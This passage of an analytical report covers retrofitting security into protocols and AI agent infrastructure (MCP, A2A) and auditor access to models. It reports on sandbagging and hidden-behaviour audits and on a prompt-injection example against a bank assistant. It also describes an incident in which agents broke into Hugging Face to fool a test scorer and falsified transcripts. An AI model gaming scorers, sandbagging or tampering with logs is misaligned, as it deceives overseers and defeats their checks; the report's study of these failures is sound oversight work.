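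Thomson and Pauly describe several limits of GREASE. It exercises only a small part of a protocol's extension mechanisms, and it wouldn't have kept the old version field usable, because a server is supposed to act on the highest version announced, not pick from a list. A developer could also write code that ignores the reserved values but still fails on a real new one. GREASE has exposed bugs in TLS, but its usefulness elsewhere is unproven. Thomson and Pauly prefer protocols that cannot work at all without their extension mechanism. Email, for example, needs named header fields even to deliver a message, and new ones appear so regularly that mail software has to handle names it doesn't know.

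People can sometimes reverse ossification. Some servers in the domain name system, which translates names into addresses, failed when they received an extension called EDNS, so developers made other software switch the extension off for those servers. In 2019 software makers and large operators jointly removed this workaround. Coordinating the change took enormous effort, and a small number of sites became unreachable for most people.

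An optional field in an agent protocol could ossify in the same way. If almost every agent left an identity field blank for five years, some servers would probably break when agents started filling it in.

### Memory safety in Android

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't, and attackers can often use this to take control of a device. The programming languages C and C++ largely rely on programmers to avoid such bugs. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them automatically. Android, Google's operating system for phones, contained a huge amount of C and C++ code.

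Google left most of that old code alone and wrote a growing share of its new code in Rust. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that about 21% of new code in these languages was in Rust. By 2025, Google's developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) reports that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink merely because other kinds of bug became more common.

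This works because old code tends to have far fewer undiscovered bugs than new code. Suppose each year's new C++ produces 100 vulnerabilities in its first year, 50 in its second, 25 in its third and so on. Eventually, people find about 200 a year. If all new code then becomes safe, the total falls to 100 in the first year, 50 in the second and 25 in the third, even though nobody rewrites the old code.

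Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code in Android has at least 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single bug, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. One bug is a small sample, and people have had less time to search the Rust code because it is newer. Even if the true number of bugs were fifty, though, Rust would still look much safer.

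Rust also saved Google's developers time. Code changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### What separated the fast retrofits from the slow ones

The IAB studies suggest that four conditions make a retrofit easier: the first adopter gains something even if nobody else follows, old and new versions can run together, a few actors can force the change, and people replace installed systems quickly. The table compares the five cases on these conditions.

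| Retrofit | Does the first adopter gain alone? | Can old and new run together? | Can a few actors force it? | How quickly does the old part go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Rarely, except on new networks short of addresses | Yes, but operators maintain both | No | Slowly |
| Encrypted web traffic | Yes, but most of the benefit goes to visitors | Yes | Yes, browser makers | Quickly |
| Route-origin validation | From checking, yes; from publishing, only if others check | Yes | Partly, through large providers and national registries | Publishing records needs no new routers |
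| TLS 1.3 | No, both ends need it | Only in disguise | Browser makers and large sites, but not over middleboxes | Browsers quickly, middleboxes slowly |
| Memory safety in Android | Yes | Yes | Yes, Google | Most old code stays |

Thaler and Aboba give most weight to whether a protocol meets a real need and whether early adopters benefit even if nobody else adopts it. Those factors explain Android and the slow adoption of IPv6, but they fit encrypted web traffic poorly. Browsers already supported HTTPS in the 1990s, so a site could protect its own visitors from then on, yet most sites didn't use it. They were like the 1,000 companies in the earlier example, each of which would lose money by adopting a safer protocol that mostly benefited others. Let's Encrypt later removed most of the cost, and browser warnings penalized sites that did nothing.

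BGP doesn't fit the same idea well. Publishing route records has spread much further than checking routes, even though a network that checks routes protects its own traffic, while one that publishes a record depends on others to check it. The likely reason is that publishing a record takes little effort and is usually harmless, while a network that starts rejecting routes may cut off its own customers. Even an immediate gain can be too small to outweigh the effort and risk of adopting a measure.

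Running the old and new versions together seems nearly essential, since TLS 1.3 could not spread until its designers found a way to do it. But it does not predict how fast the new version will spread, because IPv6 has had the same advantage for thirty years. It can even slow a retrofit. Thaler warns that people may keep deploying the old mechanism during a long overlap, which makes the eventual transition more painful. An overlap also creates a security problem, because attackers can choose the weaker version.

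A better explanation for these cases is whether anyone had the power to force a change. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certification authorities that use a certain type of cryptographic key from 15 March 2027. Affected sites have a little over three months to get a new certificate, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. No company or government has comparable power to make networks adopt IPv6.

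The same browser makers nevertheless had to accommodate faulty middleboxes in TLS 1.3. A certificate warning identifies the site at fault, but when a hidden firewall breaks a connection, the user sees only that the new browser has stopped working. The power to force a change also tends to come late. Thompson and colleagues say that high adoption made stronger measures against unencrypted sites possible, so Chrome could force the last few percent partly because of the earlier success.

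The speed at which old systems are replaced matters less than one might expect. Android improved quickly while most of its old code stayed in place, and many operators have chosen to keep using IPv4 even though they have had three decades to replace their equipment. Slow replacement is a serious obstacle when the fix has to pass through the old equipment, as TLS 1.3 did. China's providers could publish their records in a few months because the records sit in a separate database and the routers did not have to change.

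These cases suggest asking first who pays for a retrofit and who can make others adopt it, and then how old the equipment is.

### How far five cases can be trusted

Four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways, so five cases cannot show how much each one matters. The test is also somewhat circular, because Thaler drew general lessons partly from IPv6. Android is a fairer test because it was not one of the IAB's cases and did not involve a network protocol.

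A bigger problem is that all five retrofits at least partly succeeded, while plenty of others did not. Thaler and Aboba describe their cases as only a sampling, and a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) says that most ideas in one area of network design were never deployed. Anyone who studied only the five cases here would overestimate the chance of success.

Explicit Congestion Notification, one of the cases in Thaler's study, lets a router signal that it is overloaded before it starts to lose data. Early attempts to deploy it in the 2000s crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to strip out the signal. Deployment stalled until makers of server software adopted a safer default, in which a server used the feature only if the other side asked for it. Support among the top million websites then rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Lowering the risk to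 the first adopter seems to have revived deployment, much as lowering the cost did for web encryption.

The five cases prove that people can add security to an enormous installed base, sometimes within about five years, and that thirty years is sometimes not enough. They are weak evidence of how often either happens.

In all five cases, the parties could still add the missing security if enough of them cooperated. These cases are therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen with agent protocols, where the obstacle is mostly coordination, but a much poorer guide to lost training records and released weights.

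## Agent tool protocols

MCP's developers have already had to retrofit security. The first version, released in November 2024, gave servers no standard way to check who was calling them. The developers added one four months later and have changed it in every revision since. This was far quicker than the internet retrofits, but the check is still optional, and MCP still lacks several features an overseer would want.

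### How a tool call works

MCP connects two programs. The client is part of the application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant. The server offers tools, which might search a database or send an email. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather tool as its example:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns a definition of each one. It contains a name ("get_weather"), a description of what the tool does, and a schema listing the inputs it accepts, in this case a city name or zip code.
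3. The application puts these definitions into the model's input, along with the user's question.
4. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, such as "New York". The application may ask the user to approve the call.
5. The client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs.
6. The server runs the tool and returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy.
7. The application adds the result to the model's input, and the model carries on.

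A server can also reply that it needs more input from the user. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. According to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to make people confirm a query that would delete data.

The third step creates a security problem. A model reads a tool's description much as it reads instructions, so whoever writes the description can influence what the model does. Servers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, these labels are only hints, which a client must not trust unless it trusts the server.

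The server receives the tool's name and inputs, but not the user's question, the model's reasoning or the model's identity.

### Delegating to another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between independent agents, while MCP connects an agent to tools and data, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains. For example, a travel company's agent could use A2A to ask a hotel chain's agent to book a room. The hotel chain's agent would decide which tools to use and report back.

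The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* presents it as an advantage that companies can connect their agents without sharing how they work inside, but this also makes the agents harder to oversee. If a travel company's agent gave a task to a hotel's agent, the travel company's logs would show the task and the outcome but none of the hotel agent's tool calls. If the hotel's agent then delegated part of the task to a third company, the full record might not exist in any one place. Overseers would have even less to read if the agents exchanged activations instead of text.

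### Who uses the protocols and who runs them

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers and listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the applications that supported the protocol. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main official toolkits almost half a billion times a month. That figure overstates the number of users, because automated build systems download the same toolkit repeatedly.

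A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms support it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) mentions production use in supply chains and financial services. Neither counts agents or tasks, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much.

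The foundation had 247 member organisations by 13 August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). The eight founding platinum members, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seem to hold most of the power. The Stack reports that each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, its budget and the approval of new technical projects. The existing maintainers still run MCP itself, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A small group can therefore change the specification, but a change has little effect until the companies that make the big clients and servers implement it.

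### Adding authentication after launch

*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that MCP's designers had in mind one application talking to a program on the same computer. They left out authentication, which was reasonable because the operating system already controls who can run a local program. The omission became a problem when people put MCP servers on the internet.

The March 2025 revision adopted OAuth. When a client calls a protected server without credentials, the server rejects the call and indicates where to get them. The user logs in there and approves the request, and the client receives a token, which it must attach to every later call. A token can be limited to certain actions, such as reading files. If the agent tries to write a file with that token, the server can reject the call and identify the extra permission the client must request.

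Since June 2025, clients have had to name the server they want a token for, and servers have had to reject tokens meant for other servers. Otherwise, a malicious server could take a token a user gave it and try it on other servers.

Connecting to unfamiliar servers is a harder problem. An app's developer normally registers with each service in advance, but an MCP client may connect to a server that neither its developer nor its user has dealt with before. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, gives this as a reason authorization is difficult for MCP. At first, clients could register themselves on the spot under any name. The November 2025 version introduced a better method, which uses a web address as the client's ID. The login service fetches a description of the client from that address, which at least ties the client to whoever controls it. The maintainers deprecated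 self-registration in July 2026, although it still works.

The July 2026 revision also removed sessions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client using the November 2025 version had to begin with a handshake, after which the server could assign it a session ID and store information about it. This was awkward for big services, which run many copies of the same server, because either a client had to keep returning to the copy that held its session or all the copies had to share storage. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. If an online shop needs to keep track of a basket, its server gives the model a reference code, which the model includes in its next call.

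Much existing software had to change as a result. The Agentic AI Foundation expected most simple lookup servers to need only modest updates, but advised developers whose servers relied on sessions or long-running jobs to plan a broader migration. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on the ad tech industry.

The maintainers are tightening authorization more gradually. The July revision requires clients to check a login service's name whenever a reply includes it, so that they don't confuse one service with another. For now, login services are only advised to include the name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says a future revision is expected to require it and encourages developers to start including it early. If most of them do, few connections should break when the name becomes mandatory.

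### What is still optional

The Model Context Protocol specification uses "MUST" for a requirement and "SHOULD" for a recommendation, which developers can ignore if they have a good reason. Both the June 2025 and July 2026 versions label authorization as a whole "OPTIONAL", and the specification advises against using the OAuth method for servers on the user's own computer.

Human approval of tool calls and logging them for audits are both recommended ("SHOULD") rather than required ("MUST"). Changing these to "MUST" would achieve less than it seems to, because a server can't see whether a person approved a call or whether the client logged it. The client could send a message stating that someone had approved, but a careless developer could make it send that message for every call, approved or not.

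Evidence on what deployed servers do is limited. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) cites a scan by TapAuth of 518 production servers, 41% of which had no authentication. Some of these may not need it, since a server that only reports the weather can reasonably answer anyone. Sharif also has a stake in the problem, because the paper proposes Sharif's own security layer for MCP, and the software page of Sharif's company (CyberSecAI, *MCPS*) lists a pending patent.

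WorkOS (2026), which sells login software and so has a similar interest, reports that developers still widely omit both June 2025 token rules. If so, many servers and clients still did not comply with compulsory rules fifteen months after the maintainers introduced them, so making authorization compulsory would not by itself secure existing servers. Neither source measures how many servers have moved to the July 2026 version.

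### Five things an overseer would want

An overseer investigating a harmful agent would want to know which agent it was and who is responsible for it. The overseer would also benefit from tools that cannot change after approval, logs that are hard to falsify, and a way to stop the agent. Chan and colleagues proposed infrastructure for several of these purposes, including IDs for individual agents and a way to bind an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible.

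Sharif's proposal, MCPS ("MCP Secure"), is a detailed attempt to add such features to MCP. It puts an extra signed field in each message, and software that doesn't recognise the field can ignore it. Sharif submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and in May 2026 no IETF area director was responsible for this one, so it is a long way from being a standard.

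| What an overseer wants | Does MCP have it? | Could an extension add it? | What would break compatibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent identity | No, the client's name is optional and unchecked | Yes | Rejecting agents without one |
| Link to a responsible person | Partly, a token can lead to an account at one service | Yes, if somebody checks who the person is | Rejecting agents without one |
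| Tool definitions that stay fixed after approval | No, servers may change them | Yes, and a client can also do it alone | Rejecting unsigned tools |
| Tamper-evident logs | No, only advice to keep logs | Yes | Rejecting unsigned messages |
| A way to revoke or stop an agent | Partly, a service can cancel its own tokens | Yes | Making every server check a shared list |

All five could start as optional extensions, which would break compatibility only if someone made them compulsory. But an optional identity scheme is of little use against an operator who doesn't want to be identified.

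#### Identity and responsibility

Under MCPS, an agent has a "passport" containing its name, an expiry date and a public key. The agent signs its messages with the matching private key, and the server uses the public key to check them. A trust authority, like the certificate authorities behind HTTPS, signs the passport.

Sharif defines five levels of trust. Level 0 has no verification, and an agent that signs its own passport always stays there. Level 1 accepts a passport from any authority, and level 2 only from one the receiver already trusts. Level 3 also requires the authority to check that the holder controls the web address on the passport, and tools to have valid signatures. Level 4 adds a security audit and checks for cancelled passports.

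Each passport is valid for a single server address. This stops an attacker from collecting a passport at one server and presenting it at another, but an agent that uses twenty services needs twenty passports. The services can't easily tell they are dealing with the same agent unless it uses the same key everywhere, which Sharif doesn't require. Chan and colleagues saw the same gap in OAuth tokens. If a single authority issued all the passports, it could link them.

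There is a case for keeping an agent's IDs separate across services. If every service saw the same permanent ID, a clinic and a bank could compare records on someone's agent without asking anyone. An authority that links the separate IDs only for legitimate investigations would give overseers most of what they need with less surveillance of everyone else.

MCPS is less useful for establishing who is responsible for an agent. A passport's ID is random, so finding the operator requires the authority's help, and even at level 3 the authority only has to verify control of a web address, not a person's identity. An OAuth token may be traceable to a user's account, but some agents log in on their own behalf, with no user involved. A law or the services' own terms would have to require every agent to have an accountable owner, and the protocol could then carry the proof.

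#### Tool definitions

An MCP server may change its list of tools at any time, and it is advised, but not required, to notify clients that have asked for updates. Someone could therefore approve a harmless calendar tool in May, and by June their agent could be using a different tool with the same name.

MCPS detects changes to a tool's definition by computing a hash of it. The client stores the hash when it first encounters the tool and compares it with the current hash each time after that. If the hash has changed, the client warns the user or refuses the tool, depending on the trust level.

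The client could start hashing the tool definitions it receives today on its own, including those from servers that don't support MCPS. Its users would benefit even if no other client did the same. Few safety features are this easy to retrofit, so existing conventions don't lock this one out.

The hash covers a tool's name, description, inputs and author's address, but not the hints about whether it is destructive. It doesn't cover the server's code either, so the tool can start doing something else while its description stays the same. Honest changes would also trigger warnings. A person whose agent uses fifty tools, each updated four times a year, would see about four warnings a week and would probably soon stop reading them. Sharif points out that a signature proves who wrote a tool, not that it is safe.

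#### Logs

MCPS makes individual log entries hard to falsify. Each message has a signature that depends on its contents and the time, so anyone with the agent's public key can detect an edited entry. A deleted entry is harder to detect, because the messages are not numbered or linked. Developers could solve this by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that if an entry were removed, the hash in the next entry would not match.

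Investigators also have to combine logs from different companies. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, complain that every team that deploys an agent builds its own audit format and monitoring system. IETF's *References to draft-sharif-mcps-secure-mcp* lists a separate draft for a standard format. In the meantime, the July 2026 revision of MCP documents how to attach a trace identifier to a request, so that several systems can label their records of the same job. It also deprecates MCP's own logging feature in favor of OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does. The loss is probably small, since the feature was mainly for servers' diagnostic messages.

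None of this requires a change to MCP's core, and a company that wants good logs can keep them now. Logging is the only one of the five features where delay does permanent damage, because no later revision of the protocol can recreate logs that were never kept.

#### Stopping an agent

With OAuth, a service can stop accepting an agent's tokens, but this blocks the agent only at that service. Someone trying to stop an agent that uses twenty services has to contact all twenty or find the operator.

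Under MCPS, an authority can publish a signed list of cancelled passports. Clients refresh their copy every 300 seconds by default, so an agent making one call a second could make up to 300 more calls after its passport is cancelled. At level 4, a server that can't get a recent answer from the authority must refuse the agent. At levels 1 to 3, a server checks for cancellation only if its operator has turned the feature on.

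Revoking an agent's credential only blocks it from servers that check the credential. The agent keeps running and can still use other servers or do damage on its own computer. To stop it completely, someone has to shut down the program running its loop or cut off its access to the model.

### Extensions can break too

In Sharif's August 2026 draft of MCPS, the client and server exchange passports and agree on a trust level during MCP's opening handshake. MCP's maintainers had removed that handshake in July, so MCPS as drafted cannot work with a server that supports only the new version of MCP.

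Moving the exchange elsewhere would be fairly easy, because every request now has room for extra metadata. Protecting against replayed messages is a bigger problem. To stop an attacker from recording a signed message and sending it again, each message includes a random number, and the server has to store each number for about six minutes. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second would be storing about 360,000 numbers at a time. All copies of the service would need to share the list, or one copy could accept a message that another had already processed. But the July revision was meant to let servers run without shared storage, so a service that adopted MCPS would lose part of that benefit.

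MCPS shows that keeping conventions easy to change, as people who worry about lock-out usually want, also has a downside for safety. The people who maintain an optional security feature have to keep rebuilding it as others change the core for unrelated reasons.

### Whether the maintainers could make security compulsory

The July revision, backed by companies such as Amazon, Cloudflare and Google, is good evidence that MCP has not yet ossified as TLS's version field did. A2A's version 1.0 also broke compatibility with earlier versions. The Agentic AI Foundation seems aware of the risk of waiting too long, since it has created a "Sandbox" phase to reach young projects before governance becomes difficult to retrofit.

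However, removing sessions was one of the changes developers had asked for most. It made their servers cheaper and easier to run, so they had a reason to put up with the migration. A compulsory agent ID would be more like the safer protocol in the earlier example of 1,000 companies, where each company bore the burden and most of the benefit went to other people. The maintainers have shown that they can make breaking changes to MCP when its users want them, but they haven't yet had to make one that most users don't want.

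The twelve months' notice in their new deprecation policy may also slow them down. Removing a feature can take a long time. The maintainers replaced an old way of connecting to servers over the web in March 2025 but only formally deprecated it in July 2026. With another year before removal, it will have lasted at least 28 months after its replacement arrived. Even after it is removed from the specification, existing servers can keep using it, and makers of clients have an incentive to keep supporting old servers that their customers use.

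A shared protocol does help overseers by giving them a common place to monitor agents. A company can route its agents' MCP traffic through a gateway, a program that inspects each call before passing it on. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) describes one that can intercept calls, detect changed tool definitions and keep an audit record. The July revision made gateways easier to build by requiring each web request to name the method and tool in its header, so a gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the whole message. If every vendor used a private format, the company would need a separate monitor for each.

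A gateway only covers traffic that goes through it. An agent that runs commands directly on a computer, or clicks through a website as a person would, may not use MCP at all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share rules, and those on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Gateways suit the first kind. On the open internet, where identity matters most, the overseer usually doesn't control the client and can't make its traffic go through a gateway.

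A reviewer can also see a call without knowing that it is wrong. Kumar and Jha describe a fictional bank assistant that may read the news and draft emails. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, the assistant drafts an email telling a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. The logs are complete, and the assistant uses only the tools it is allowed to use. The system lacks a rule that text from the news must not produce advice to a client, and none of the five features would have supplied one.

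### Who could force the change

The web's move to encryption suggests that a few powerful companies, in that case the browser makers, can force a retrofit that the people who write the specification cannot. For MCP, those companies are the ones behind the most popular clients. If ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini all blocked unauthenticated servers that handle private data, operators would probably fix or abandon most of those servers within a year or two.

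Agent identity requires servers to put pressure on clients, rather than the reverse. That is harder because there are thousands of servers, and most are too small to turn customers away. The protocol is also open, so an operator who wants to stay anonymous can write their own client. An identity that works across services is therefore the closest of the five features to meeting the conditions for lock-out, at least for agents whose operators run the model privately, which the log searches that Chocron and colleagues proposed would not cover.

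The exceptions are services that agents can't do without. A payment network can insist on knowing who is behind an agent, because the agent needs a way to pay for what it buys. Visa joined the foundation in August and already has its own Trusted Agent Protocol. If payment networks required identification, a large share of commercial agents could be covered without any change to MCP, but agents that never buy anything would not be.

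## Access to models only through an API

Searching hosting companies' logs for an agent works only because those companies, rather than their customers, run the models. This also lets the companies decide what everyone else, including an outside auditor, can find out about a model. Developers have recently become less willing to show the text their models write while reasoning. But they could reverse that on their own, so it is not obvious that this convention would make later alignment measures hard to add.

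### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the first full case that auditors need more than a model's outputs. They call output-only access "black-box", and they add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code and the results of internal tests. Between black-box and white-box lies a grey area that people divide differently. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the auditor chooses, counts as white-box for Casper and colleagues. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mostly count it as grey-box. It is clearer to name the thing itself. (A token in this table is a word or part of a word, not a login credential.)

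| Access | What the auditor can do | What that can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send prompts and read the answers | That a failure exists, if some prompt triggers it |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each possible next token was | How close the model came to an answer it didn't give |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on chosen examples | Whether it has an ability that it doesn't normally show |
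| Activations | Run probes and other interpretability tools | Whether it represents something that it doesn't write |
| Weights | Run, alter and copy the whole model | All of the above, at any time and without the developer's help |
| Training records | Search the data, code and internal test results | Where a fault came from |

Outputs are poor evidence that a failure is absent. If an auditor sends 10,000 prompts that resemble ordinary use and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would give 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The audit would probably miss a failure that needs a rare trigger, such as a secret phrase planted in training.

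Token probabilities let auditors find some rare failures with fewer queries. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply with "Sure" instead of a refusal, an auditor who sees only the replies has to ask about 10,000 times to see it once, while one who can also see the probabilities needs a single query.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to show why access to activations helps auditors. An auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to users' politics can collect answers and look for slanted ones. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, that is much stronger evidence that the model isn't pandering than a lack of slanted answers would be, although a classifier may also fail because it is poorly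 designed or trained.

### Whether auditors need more than outputs

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why a model's outputs alone aren't enough for an audit. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match how it produced the answer. Many of the best algorithms for finding prompts that cause harmful outputs use gradients, which show how to change an input to make a harmful output more likely. Without gradients, an auditor has to search by trial and error.

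The last point is weaker than it looks, because attacks transfer between models. Several of the strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box algorithm on an open model and then trying the result on the closed models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats output access as the necessary minimum for an audit, partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A probe, by contrast, can be wrong about what a model will do.

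Later experiments have had mixed results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability on a test. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had 160 person-hours to find those two using transcripts, prompts and probes on activations. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three models. The probes worked better than the transcripts, but they also responded to harmless quirks that the first team had trained into the models, such as overusing double negatives.

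The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the team still got only two of five right. These mistakes matter less to someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the fine-tuned score is the relevant measure. The experiment was small, though, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

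*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that the best tool for uncovering hidden behaviours relied on a model's outputs rather than its activations. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. Tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models but made almost no difference on models trained from example conversations. The best tool's advantage also largely disappeared on the hardest models.

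The investigator may be part of the explanation, because it often failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied. The best-performing tool also needed more access than a chat user gets. It gave the model raw text to continue, without the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. "Black-box" access in a laboratory can therefore allow much more than a customer's access does.

The best evidence that access to activations helps auditors comes from Anthropic's test of its own tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how Anthropic trained one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. Auditors tried to find a hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into Claude Haiku 3.5. They succeeded 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability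 tools. In earlier experiments, those other tools had worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data, which the auditors didn't have this time.

The tool's explanations also suggested that Claude recognised 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark as tests, but they showed signs of this recognition in less than 1% of real conversations. The explanations can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for themes in them instead of trusting single claims. But if the pattern is real, an auditor who sees only outputs has no good way to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

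Auditors can therefore work with only a model's outputs, and for finding many hidden behaviours this may be nearly as good as any other kind of access. The measures that clearly need more access are fine-tuning to reveal concealed abilities and reading activations to find out whether a test was realistic.

### What developers stopped showing

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, ChatGPT showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text, as Willison reported in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the API doesn't show the reasoning tokens either, although customers pay for them.

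Anthropic was at first more open about its models' reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, newer models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. No setting returns the original reasoning, and some models may refuse if a customer prompts them to write it out in the answer.

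Suppose a company's agent pays the wrong supplier. The company can read a summary of the agent's reasoning, but it can't check whether the summary left out the step where things went wrong. Anthropic also sends an encrypted copy of the complete reasoning, which the customer's software returns with the next request, but only Anthropic can decrypt it. A company that saved these copies could perhaps have Anthropic decrypt them after an incident, if Anthropic still had the keys and agreed.

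Token probabilities are also sensitive because they can reveal how wide a model is. A model typically produces its scores for, say, 100,000 possible tokens by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix. The length of that list is the model's width. If the list has 4,000 numbers, the scores from 10,000 different prompts can vary in only about 4,000 independent directions, and anyone who collects enough scores can count them. Charnock and colleagues list this among the risks of giving evaluators more than outputs, and report that evaluators often get only outputs.

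Old versions of a model are also hard to obtain. To repeat an earlier test, an auditor needs the same version, which the developer may have retired. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that a developer can also update a model without announcing it. If a model's answer caused harm in March and an investigator gets a different answer in June, the investigator can't tell whether the model changed or the answer varied by chance.

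Developers have an obvious competitive motive for hiding reasoning, since a rival could train its own model on the text. The only reason Anthropic mentions is preventing misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives a reason more related to safety in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning because publication would put developers under pressure to "sanitize" it. If a model's private reasoning regularly appeared in newspapers, its developer would be tempted to train the model to reason more politely. That would make the reasoning less useful to the developer's own monitors, which rely on it to catch bad plans.

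This is a good argument against publishing a model's raw reasoning, even though the companies making it have other reasons to want secrecy. It applies much less to showing that reasoning to an auditor in confidence, because an auditor looking for bad plans doesn't need the reasoning to be polite.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI did show outsiders raw reasoning after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the researchers' access in unusual detail.

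Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, of which OpenAI had planned only the first. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts for the first two visits. By the last, the reviewers had about 1,300, all with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading. The reviewers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits for this work. METR warns that the AI agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

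Hugging Face's logs had shown what the intruders did, and access to the raw reasoning showed why. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart during a hacking test, but they had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not test an explanation in the natural way, by rerunning the situation with one detail changed.

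The investigators also had to rely on transcripts that some agents had tampered with. In about 7% of them, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability. Activations might have given investigators a source of evidence that the agents were not trying to edit. Henry concedes that the tools for reading activations over long agent tasks are still immature.

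OpenAI also controlled the terms. It set the dates under investigation, and it agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of raw reasoning in the public report, while the private report had more than a hundred. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls. An auditor with a legal right of access would have had less reason for this concern.

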